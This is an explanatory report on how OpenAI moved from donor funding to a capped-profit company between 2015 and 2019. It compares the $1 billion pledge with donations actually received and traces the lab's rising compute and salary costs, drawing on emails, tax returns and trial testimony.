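# OpenAI's move from donations to a capped-profit company, 2015 to 2019

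## OpenAI's first four years and the argument drawn from them

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In March 2019 its leaders set up a company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI's leaders say they made the change because the work cost far more than donors could supply. People now often cite the episode as evidence for the broader claim that donations cannot fund an AI lab at the frontier, meaning one that builds models at or near the highest capability of its time.

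### The founders and their worry about Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, proposed the idea to Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, in an email on 25 May 2015. The email is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong that consists mostly of court exhibits. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He had in mind a kind of Manhattan Project in which the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The first proposal therefore included both charitable ownership and startup rewards, which later came into conflict.

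Google owned DeepMind, the London lab that many people in the field regarded as the leader. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Two months later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told a jury a decade later that OpenAI was a nonprofit because he worried about safety and about companies like Google being in sole control. The 2016 emails are better evidence than the testimony because he wrote them before he had a stake in a lawsuit.

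Altman and Musk became co-chairs. Altman later became chief executive and devised the investment scheme that replaced donations. Musk, one of the main early donors, left in February 2018. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, whom Fortune (2015) described as a former Google research scientist, directed the research. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was among the backers both before and after the change. By OpenAI's account, he covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld money in late 2017, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors in OpenAI LP.

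In an announcement signed by Brockman and Sutskever on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a nonprofit, it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. The founders expected human-level AI to arrive but could not predict when. They wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Nine funders had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

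The announcement does not mention Google. That was probably deliberate, because Brockman had told Musk in November that he hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day with the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". It is unclear why the version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

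### Charity, compute and AGI

The founders set up OpenAI as a US charity. Under the *Exemption requirements* of the IRS, the federal tax authority, a charity must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, which include scientific work, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. In return, it is exempt from federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may pay reasonable salaries, as the IRS explains in its guidance on private benefit. It may also run a surplus, as long as it keeps that money for its purpose.

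A charity cannot sell shares, because it cannot offer investors a claim on future profits. If OpenAI wanted investors, it needed a second legal entity for them to invest in.

OpenAI's assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, which drew on the charity's application for tax exemption. In the same application, OpenAI told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". That plan ruled out most ways of earning money and left gifts, grants, loans and suppliers' discounts. OpenAI could change the plan later, but a lawyer who advises nonprofits told the Associated Press that a charity has to report such changes on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done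 so.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips and cloud services that supply it. A lab can buy chips or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Providers sometimes give away or discount computing through compute credits, which a charity can accept in place of cash.

The amount of compute a lab needs determines what kind of funding can sustain it, and Sutskever's view of how much was needed changed quickly. In February 2016 he told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of machines helped but played "a less important role". A lab run on that view would spend mostly on salaries. By July 2017 he was writing that if the computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI".

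OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition, based on economic output, helps explain why investors might take an interest in a lab with no products. Such a system would presumably be worth a great deal to whoever owned it.

### Timeline, November 2015 to July 2019

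Most of the dates below come from OpenAI (2024), a chronology the company published in December 2024, while Musk was suing it. The company chose which emails to include. Several of the important ones, including Musk's of 20 September 2017, also appear in the court exhibits, one with slightly different wording.

- 20 November 2015: Altman describes a planned Delaware nonprofit to Musk, who replies that a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.
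- 11 December 2015: Brockman and Sutskever announce OpenAI.
- 12 July 2017: Sutskever tells Musk and Brockman there is reason to believe that AGI will take less than $10 billion in hardware.
- 11 August 2017: An OpenAI program beats top human players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk calls this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.
- 20 September 2017: Talks about turning to a for-profit company collapse over who would control it. Musk says he will stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly commit to stay.
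- 31 January 2018: Musk writes that OpenAI is "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".
- 20 February 2018: Musk holds a farewell meeting with the staff and gives up his place on the board.
- April 2018: OpenAI releases its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on the 10th. Altman is by now planning to sell equity with a fixed maximum return.
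- 26 December 2018: Musk writes that OpenAI "needs billions per year immediately or forget it".
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft's $1 billion investment becomes public. In the announcement OpenAI (2019) explains that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power".

### What OpenAI's leaders concluded

The leaders first gave their reasons in public in the post of 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and it wanted "to increase our ability to raise capital while still serving our mission". In *The OpenAI Mission*, a personal post, Brockman and Sutskever likewise gave the new structure's purpose as "in particular to raise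 more capital".

Neither post contains the claim that donors had turned OpenAI down. A draft that Altman sent Musk five days before the announcement came closer, with the sentence "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". It also explained that the leaders had considered an ordinary for-profit but were afraid it would mean giving up the mission. OpenAI left both statements out of the published version. People cut drafts for many reasons, so the deletion alone doesn't show much, but the draft is the plainest account of the problem from that time.

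The later posts are more direct. On 5 March 2024, in reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its leaders had realised in early 2017 how much compute AGI would take. It said they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them "thought we'd be able to raise as the non-profit". This describes what they expected to be able to raise, but doesn't show how many donors they had asked.

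By 27 December 2024, OpenAI was presenting the expectation as fact. Its board was considering another change of structure, again to raise more capital, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that the mission had required far more money "than we could obtain with donations". It said it had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Altman went a little further when he testified in May 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argued that a for-profit structure was the *only* way to raise what OpenAI needed. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman was right.

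In each of these later cases, OpenAI stood to gain from this account because it was defending a lawsuit or justifying a restructuring. That is a reason to check the account against what the founders wrote to each other at the time, though it doesn't suggest the account is false.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Donors funded OpenAI in earnest.
2. OpenAI's work needed billions of dollars.
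3. Donors would not supply billions.
4. OpenAI had no acceptable source of the money other than investors.

Therefore OpenAI had to take investors. A further step generalises from this one case: donations cannot fund any frontier lab.

Whether donors seriously tried to fund OpenAI matters little to the conclusion about OpenAI itself, because the lab might have had to take investors even if its donors had given next to nothing. The general conclusion about donations does depend on it, because if nobody seriously tried to run OpenAI on donations, the episode is little evidence of what donations can do.

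The argument that OpenAI "needed" billions also assumes that its goal was to work at the frontier of AI. A smaller lab that studied safety or advised governments could have continued on far less. OpenAI had rejected that option in its Charter, where it wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The people involved dispute most of the steps:

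- On whether donors funded OpenAI in earnest, the doubts come partly from OpenAI's own side, whose lawyer William Savitt pressed Musk at the trial until he conceded that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million, as Bloomberg reported.
- Hardly anyone disputes that the work needed billions, Musk least of all, though there is room to argue about when, since Altman told him in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth".
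- The founders disagreed about how much donors would give: in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, according to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI.
- Musk did not accept that OpenAI had to turn to outside investors, and in early 2018 he wanted Tesla to pay for the work.

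Musk's lawyers also reject the conclusion that OpenAI had no choice. They say Altman and Brockman created the for-profit to enrich themselves (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

The general version of the argument predates all of OpenAI's posts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had helped recruit to Tesla, made it in an email to Musk on the night of 31 January 2018. He wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and that Google's parent company, which had earned about $20 billion that year, could easily afford it. OpenAI, he argued, was "burning cash", and its funding model could not reach the scale to compete seriously with Google. Earlier that day, Musk had listed a major expansion of OpenAI, which "would require a major increase in funds donated", as one of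 two possible paths. By the next morning, he was telling Brockman and Sutskever that Karpathy was "exactly right".

Karpathy was not neutral, since he worked for Tesla and proposed that OpenAI attach itself to the company. He was also nearly as pessimistic about investors as about donations. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would take effort away from research and investors might push in the wrong directions. He also thought it was unclear whether such a company could ever catch up with Google.

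## The billion-dollar pledge and the money donated

The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in December 2015 looks like strong evidence that donors funded the lab in earnest. Over the next five years, though, OpenAI received only about $133 million in contributions. To make sense of the gap, it helps to separate five kinds of support:

- A commitment, or pledge, is a statement that someone will give money. It may or may not bind the person who makes it. The $1 billion was a commitment.
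- A binding promise is one that a court would enforce. The closest OpenAI came was probably a $20 million promise in 2017, which it treated as unconditional and counted as income in its audited accounts before the money arrived.
- A donation is money or property that the charity has actually received. Tax returns use the word "contributions", and OpenAI's came to $133.2 million.
- A loan is money that the charity has to pay back. Altman's $10 million in 2016 was a loan, although he seems to have turned part of it into a donation.
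- Compute credits and discounts, unlike cash, can't pay salaries. OpenAI puts what it got from three cloud providers at more than $100 million.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI's published reply to Musk's lawsuit in March 2024. In October 2015 Altman hoped for at least that much from Musk alone. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a guide to the trial exhibits, describes an email in which Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether he could give another $30 million over five years. Altman also hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week". He didn't expect Mark Zuckerberg to join, because Facebook had its own AI lab. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong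 direction.

The $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. He wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless", and that they should "say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment". He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Musk chose the figure for how it would sound, and as far as the emails show, nobody reached it by adding up what the funders had offered. His offer to cover the difference gave the others some basis for announcing it.

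Musk was probably trying to impress researchers. While he and Altman were drafting the announcement, Musk wrote that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent", The Verge reports. His draft warned that the pay was low compared with what other employers would offer. Anyone considering a pay cut to join a new charity would want to know that it could survive for a few years, and the $1 billion figure was reassuring.

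In the published version, OpenAI named nine funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit connected to Y Combinator. It wrote that they "are donating" and had committed $1 billion "in total". It did not say how much each would give, by when or on what conditions. By the end of 2017 OpenAI had received $47 million, less than 5% of the pledge. This was consistent with the announcement, since OpenAI had planned to spend so little of the money at first.

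Reporters have sometimes credited the whole sum to one funder. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence is for all* printed "Commits $1 billion for OpenAI" beneath a headline about Vishal Sikka, the chief executive of Infosys, although the article attributed the sum to all the funders. Bloomberg wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had announced a commitment by Musk of as much as $1 billion. The announcement contains no such statement, but Bloomberg's version is close to what Musk had offered in private. He conceded on the witness stand that he had spoken of committing up to that amount, according to Techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

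### What OpenAI received

US charities report their contributions on Form 990, an annual IRS return. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects OpenAI's returns.

| Year | Contributions | Total so far | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13.8 million | 1.4% |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47.0 million | 4.7% |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96.9 million | 9.7% |
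| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130.5 million | 13.1% |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133.2 million | 13.3% |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133.2 million | 13.3% |

OpenAI (2025) reported the same total, $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020, in a motion asking the court to decide Musk's claims without a trial.

The figures for 2017 and 2018 are a little misleading. The *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* in OpenAI's 2018 tax return explains that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI included the gift in its audited accounts for 2017 but in its tax return for 2018. Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' returns, lists audited revenue of $29,968,631 for 2018, exactly $20 million less than the revenue on the tax return.

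According to the tax figures, donations rose by half in 2018, the year before OpenAI turned to investors. But counting donations by the date they were promised moves the $20 million back to 2017 and gives totals of about $53 million in 2017, $30 million in 2018 and $34 million in 2019. Donors' support had therefore probably peaked by the end of 2017, although it did not collapse until 2020.

Some of the contributions were not cash. For 2016, Siviq lists one noncash contribution of $3,784,637, with "Loan Balance" as the method of valuing it. The rest of that year's contributions total exactly $10 million. The most likely explanation is that Altman forgave the part of his loan that OpenAI had already drawn. At the end of 2016, OpenAI reported total liabilities of only $92,657, so it no longer owed him anything close to $10 million. In 2018, the noncash contributions were $5.0 million in publicly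 traded securities, $600,000 in intellectual property and about $14,000 in other gifts.

OpenAI gave a slightly higher total in December 2024, when it wrote that it had raised $137 million in cash, without giving a breakdown. A higher cash total is odd, because the $133.2 million in its tax returns already includes some gifts that were not cash. OpenAI may have also counted another $5.0 million it received in 2023. All contributions up to 2024, excluding the intellectual property and the small unexplained item, add up to $137.6 million, but this is only a guess at what OpenAI counted. On either figure, donors had supplied about 13 or 14% of the $1 billion.

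### Computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Cloud providers also gave OpenAI credits and discounts. In the same post, OpenAI put these at $1.8 million from Amazon and "$50M or more" each from Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. These total at least $101.8 million, about three quarters as much as the cash. Counting both, OpenAI raised at least $239 million, or 24% of the pledge.

The higher percentage deserves some caution because OpenAI did not explain how it valued the credits and discounts. If it used list prices, the providers may have given up much less than the stated amount, especially on machines that would otherwise have been idle. The providers also had commercial reasons to help. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces a January 2026 ruling in which the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, described Microsoft's support in 2016 as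 discounted computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor. That support was partly a donation and partly a trade.

The credits and discounts seem to be separate from the $133.2 million. Charities generally leave donated services out of the contributions they report on Form 990, and none of the noncash gifts OpenAI itemised for 2016 or 2018 looks like cloud computing.

Amazon was the only cloud provider among the nine funders of 2015, and it gave by far the least. Google, whose lead had worried the founders, gave at least 27 times as much.

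OpenAI also got a supercomputer from the chipmaker Nvidia, though it may have paid for it. In April 2016 Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. According to The Verge, Huang gave OpenAI the machine, but the only noncash contribution OpenAI reported for that year was the loan balance. OpenAI therefore either paid for the computer or did not report it as a gift.

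### How much Musk gave

Musk has given several figures for how much he donated to OpenAI. Fortune (2023) quoted a March 2023 post in which he wrote that he had donated "~$100M". A week later he claimed to have given "the first $100 million", according to The Tribune, and he later told CNBC that he was unsure of the number but that it was on the order of $50 million. The Tribune also reported an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which could trace only about $15 million to him. In March 2024, OpenAI put the figure at "less than $45M". Musk testified at the trial that he had given $38 million.

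The $38 million is the best supported of these figures. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent from $38 million leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. This fits an August 2017 email in which Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told Musk he had held off on the next payment. OpenAI's "less than $45M" is also consistent with $38 million, since it was an upper limit.

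TechCrunch probably found so little because Musk did not pay OpenAI directly. At first he gave through YC.org, a Y Combinator charity that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, accepting tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI until the IRS recognised it as a charity. Later he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to one of these funds takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund where to send it. The fund appears as the giver in public tax returns, so an outsider usually can't tell whose money it was.

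In their 2025 motion, OpenAI's lawyers used the same facts to argue that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI at all, because the money legally belonged to YC.org and the funds by the time OpenAI received it. Gonzalez Rogers held that giving through an intermediary did not take away his right to sue. She noted that neither side had identified an instance in which YC.org or a fund had failed to pass on his money when directed. About $38 million that was originally Musk's reached OpenAI because he wanted it to.

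There is no comparable support for the $100 million figure. In his testimony, Musk pointed out that he had also contributed his reputation, his ideas and OpenAI's name. These were probably worth something, since Altman had asked him in June 2015 to be at least publicly supportive, to help with recruiting. But Musk's 2023 posts were about money he had "donated", and they overstated that amount by a factor of more than two.

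Musk was more accurate about his share in 2017. Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". He had given roughly $28 million by then, which is the $38 million minus the nearly $10 million in rent he paid after leaving the board. OpenAI's contributions for 2016 and 2017, excluding the loan balance, came to $43.2 million, so Musk's share was about 65%. It would have been 70% on the day he said it if donors gave around $3 million of the 2017 money in the last eight weeks of the year, which is quite possible.

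Musk's share of donations fell as other donors gave more. His share drops to about 44% if the $20 million promised in 2017 is added to the money received by the end of that year, and by 2020 it was under 29%. Legal Reader, citing The Guardian, reports Musk's claim that his $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding. That percentage is roughly right for the $28 million he had given by late 2017, as a share of all contributions in 2016 and 2017, but wrong for the full $38 million. The full amount includes rent he paid as late as 2020, by which time OpenAI had received more than three times that much from all its donors.

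### The other donors

By OpenAI's count, donors other than Musk gave more than $90 million. These donors are hard to identify because the IRS does not publish the names of donors to charities like OpenAI, and the part of the 2025 motion where OpenAI broke down the $133.2 million is redacted.

The largest gift with a public record came from a funder outside the original nine. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the grant, which was to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, is listed as a director in OpenAI's returns from 2017 to 2021. If Open Philanthropy paid the whole grant, it gave nearly as much as Musk, and the two together supplied about half of all contributions.

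Open Philanthropy may not have been the donor of the $20 million promised in 2017. The two payments left on its grant after the first add up to that amount, but this could easily be a coincidence, since those payments were due a year apart and OpenAI reported receiving the full $20 million in 2018.

For the funders whom OpenAI named in 2015, the public evidence is patchy:

- Musk gave about $38 million.
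- Altman probably gave the $3.8 million loan balance, and may have given more.
- Hoffman stepped in when Musk held back money in late 2017, but OpenAI has not published the amount in its accounts of the episode.
- Amazon gave $1.8 million in credits and discounts.
- YC.org passed on money from Musk, which makes it a channel and not a separate source for those gifts. YC Research, the name on the 2015 list, has no sum of its own in the published evidence.
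- No published document ties a specific sum to Brockman, Livingston, Thiel or Infosys.

Musk believed that some of the other backers had paid nothing. At a November 2017 meeting, according to Brockman's notes, he complained that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed". He didn't name them, and he had a reason to exaggerate because he was then arguing that donors would never pay for OpenAI. The lack of a recorded donation doesn't prove him right either, because Thiel or Livingston could have given through a donor-advised fund, as he did.

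The 2016 figures support his complaint, at least for the first year. Musk's foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, which passed the same amount to OpenAI. That amount equals everything OpenAI reported receiving that year apart from the loan balance. If that reading of the returns is right, Musk and Altman were the only ones of the nine whose money reached OpenAI as a contribution in 2016.

Subtracting Musk's $38 million, Open Philanthropy's $30 million and the loan balance from the $133.2 million leaves about $61 million, or 46%, which must have come from donors whose individual gifts are not public. One of them gave the $5.0 million in securities in 2018. These donors had nearly stopped giving by 2020. Musk paid rent until September of that year, and if he paid it at an even rate, it would account for most or all of the year's $2.7 million.

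### Could OpenAI have collected the rest?

The published emails, tax returns and testimony contain no sign that OpenAI ever asked the nine funders for the remaining $867 million. It probably could not have forced them to pay. US courts generally enforce a promise to give money only if the charity gave something in return or reasonably acted on the promise. OpenAI might have argued that it had hired people because of the pledge, but it would first have had to establish how much each funder owed, and the announcement did not include individual amounts.

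Musk's offer to cover whatever the others didn't provide was more specific. Other donors gave about $95 million of the $1 billion, so, read literally, the offer would have required him to give around $905 million. He gave $38 million. But the offer was one sentence in an email about what to announce, and it set no date for payment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged having no contract with OpenAI about the terms of his donation. OpenAI's lawyer was trying to show that the company had not broken an agreement with Musk, but the lack of a contract would have been just as much of a problem for OpenAI if it had tried to make him pay.

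OpenAI's bookkeeping also suggests that it did not consider itself owed the $1 billion. In the note to its 2018 return, it explained that its audited accounts counted unconditional promises as revenue when donors made them. It singled out the $20 million promise as falling under that rule.

By November 2017 Musk no longer seemed to see himself as the guarantor. He told Brockman that he "thought I'd be one piece" of the funding, which is hard to reconcile with his offer two years earlier. In the same notes, Brockman recorded Zilis saying that of course Musk wouldn't risk his own money, because he would not give up on Mars. The remark is secondhand, and OpenAI published it during a lawsuit, so it isn't strong evidence of what Musk had decided, but it suggests that people close to the talks had stopped counting on his offer.

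Since OpenAI had no practical way to make Musk pay, he could decide each quarter whether to send the next $5 million. That gave him a good deal of power over the charity, which had received most of its cash from him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had used his funding promises to bully the other founders. The lawyer was arguing OpenAI's case, and a donor is entitled to stop giving to an organisation he has lost faith in, but Musk did attach a condition to further money in his email of September 2017.

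## What the research cost and what it was expected to cost

Musk's quarterly payment of $5 million would have covered about 70% of OpenAI's spending in an average quarter of 2017, but less than 40% a year later. Costs were rising quickly, and OpenAI's leaders expected them to rise much further. It is easy to mix up what the lab spent with what its leaders thought it would need, and the amounts are very different:

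- OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, the last full year before it announced OpenAI LP.
- In November 2017 Brockman put its needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million.
- Between 2017 and 2019 its leaders thought that building AGI would take around $10 billion in all.

Only the $10 billion figure supports the claim that OpenAI's work needed billions, and it was a forecast.

### Spending from 2016 to 2018

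The totals below come from the tax returns ProPublica collected. Most of the breakdown comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the 2018 return, and from Siviq's page for 2016. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $7.1 million | $2.3 million | $1.9 million | $11.2 million |
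| 2017 | $15.8 million | $7.9 million | $5.0 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $15.4 million | $30.6 million | $5.6 million | $51.5 million |

Siviq's summary of the 2018 expenses leaves out the largest one. It appears only in the underlying data, as "Cloud Computing Expenses" of $30,574,302.

OpenAI's cloud computing bill grew 13-fold between 2016 and 2018, rising from a fifth of its total spending to almost three fifths. In 2016, OpenAI had spent most of its money on people. Cloud computing accounted for $22.7 million of the $22.9 million increase in total expenses between 2017 and 2018.

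OpenAI probably used more computing than its bills suggest. The bills come to about $41 million for the three years, but OpenAI valued the credits and discounts it received at more than $100 million. It hasn't published when it used them. If it used a large part before 2019, its research would have cost far more at list prices.

Donations covered everything OpenAI spent from 2016 to 2018. It received $96.9 million in contributions and spent $91.5 million, but its net assets were only $2.2 million at the end of 2018. From 2019, the charity's returns no longer show what the research cost, because most of the work moved to OpenAI LP. The charity's own expenses fell to $3.3 million that year.

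### Salaries and staff

Sutskever was the best-paid employee at first. According to ProPublica, he earned $1.9 million in 2016, and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist known for inventing a way to generate realistic images, earned $808,243. Together they accounted for more than a third of that year's pay and benefits. Brockman earned $175,000, and Musk and Altman took no pay.

In 2017 Sutskever earned $748,908, and five other researchers earned more than $400,000 each, including Karpathy, who left for Tesla that year. In 2018 the highest salary was John Schulman's, at $541,667, and Sutskever earned $175,000, the same as Brockman. The early figures may include signing bonuses, which would explain why OpenAI's total pay fell slightly in 2018 even as it hired more people.

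These salaries were large for a charity, but not always enough to keep staff. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, which OpenAI published in 2024, Brockman wrote, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He was defending his record to an unhappy donor, so he had more reason to play down any other complaints from staff than to invent a problem with pay. The problem is also plausible because other employers could add shares to a salary.

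OpenAI also planned to hire many more people. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 55 employees to 80 by January 2018, 120 a year later and 200 by January 2020. Six months later Brockman proposed 100 by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020.

OpenAI reported 113 employees for 2018, at an average cost of about $136,000. At that rate, the staff of 900 in Brockman's plan would have cost more than $120 million a year, not counting computers. That is more than OpenAI had spent on everything up to then. The true cost would probably have been higher, because the 113 includes people who worked for only part of the year.

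### Why large clusters began to matter

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of his fortnightly updates, and he began with compute. A lab can use a cluster of machines to run many experiments side by side or one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

Until recently, a large cluster let a lab run more experiments, but each one was still limited to roughly what a single machine could handle. Google's huge clusters therefore gave it only a modest advantage, and a university lab could compete.

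Then several groups worked out how to run one experiment on hundreds of GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once, which suits it to training neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI. With hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors, a lab could run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to be competitive was now 10 to 100 times larger.

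He used OpenAI's work on Dota 2 as an example. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it covered only the one-on-one game with very small neural networks. The full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

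Brockman gave a similar account at the trial. Lawler and Lopatto (2026), who covered it for The Verge, quote him as saying that the first Dota program trained on 16 cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and "the AI got 2x better". He was recalling events from nine years earlier and didn't explain how he measured "better". But Sutskever had also written at the time, in June 2017, that adding computing power improved the program's performance.

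The full game needed much more than Sutskever's minimum. In the summer of 2018 OpenAI rented 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs from Google for several weeks, more than 100 times the cores it had used per experiment a year earlier. Its program beat a team of players ranked in the top 0.05%. The rental was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI's cloud bill almost quadrupled that year.

Altman and Sutskever both told the jury that the one-on-one victory of August 2017 was a turning point. According to a 2026 article on the trial, *Could anything but profit steer AI*, Altman testified that Musk wanted to "figure out how to get way more capital" immediately afterwards. Sutskever said the victory started the discussion about whether to create a for-profit company. He seems to have misremembered slightly, because Brockman had proposed a for-profit to Musk by email three weeks before the match. The victory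 more likely sped up a discussion that had begun because of the cost of computing.

### The 5,000 GPUs and the $10 billion

Sutskever set out a budget for the research on 12 July 2017, in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He observed that breakthroughs in AI had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment took longer, researchers lost track of what they were doing. If it took less time, they made the model bigger. The speed of a lab's hardware therefore limited which breakthroughs it could make. He compared AI to particle physics, where a brilliant team can discover nothing if its accelerator is too small.

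He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year.

OpenAI's donors could easily have paid for the whole plan, which would have cost at most $18 million. Musk alone was giving $20 million a year. OpenAI rented computing instead and apparently never bought the GPUs, at least not through the charity, since all the equipment on the charity's books at the end of 2018 had cost only $1.9 million.

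The $10 billion figure comes from the same email, in which Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year but could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. He didn't include a calculation, but he expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in total. If the estimate depended on that, it was bound to be too low, because Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020 was only about two and a half times as fast as its 2017 chip by Nvidia's published specifications.

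Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. It was not, which is another reason to treat his figures as rough guesses.

Sutskever didn't say when OpenAI would have to spend the $10 billion. If its hardware spending had begun at $18 million in the year to mid-2018 and quadrupled every year, about as fast as its cloud bill grew in 2018, it would have spent about $70 million in the second year, $290 million in the third, $1.2 billion in the fourth and $4.6 billion in the fifth. The total would have passed $10 billion in the sixth year. On these assumptions, OpenAI could have managed on tens of millions of dollars until mid-2019, but would have needed more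 than $1 billion a year by 2021.

The phrase "billions of dollars per year" in OpenAI's March 2024 account makes the need sound more immediate than it does in the emails and notes from 2017 that the company has published, where no estimate for a single year is that high. Musk demanded billions a year "immediately" in December 2018. The leaders may well have expected to need that much eventually, but in 2017 they were asking for far less.

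### What OpenAI needed for 2018 and 2019

The $150 million estimate comes from the notes of 6 November 2017 that OpenAI published. Brockman, who was working out what to tell Musk about OpenAI's future, wrote that "we need, upper bound, $150M for 2018" and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

In July Sutskever had written that the lab was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", and Brockman's remark suggests that it still couldn't make good use of much more money in November. Both statements make it harder to argue that a shortage of money was already holding OpenAI back. But Brockman expected OpenAI to be in a "totally diff world" after it had finished its robot hand and won the five-player game.

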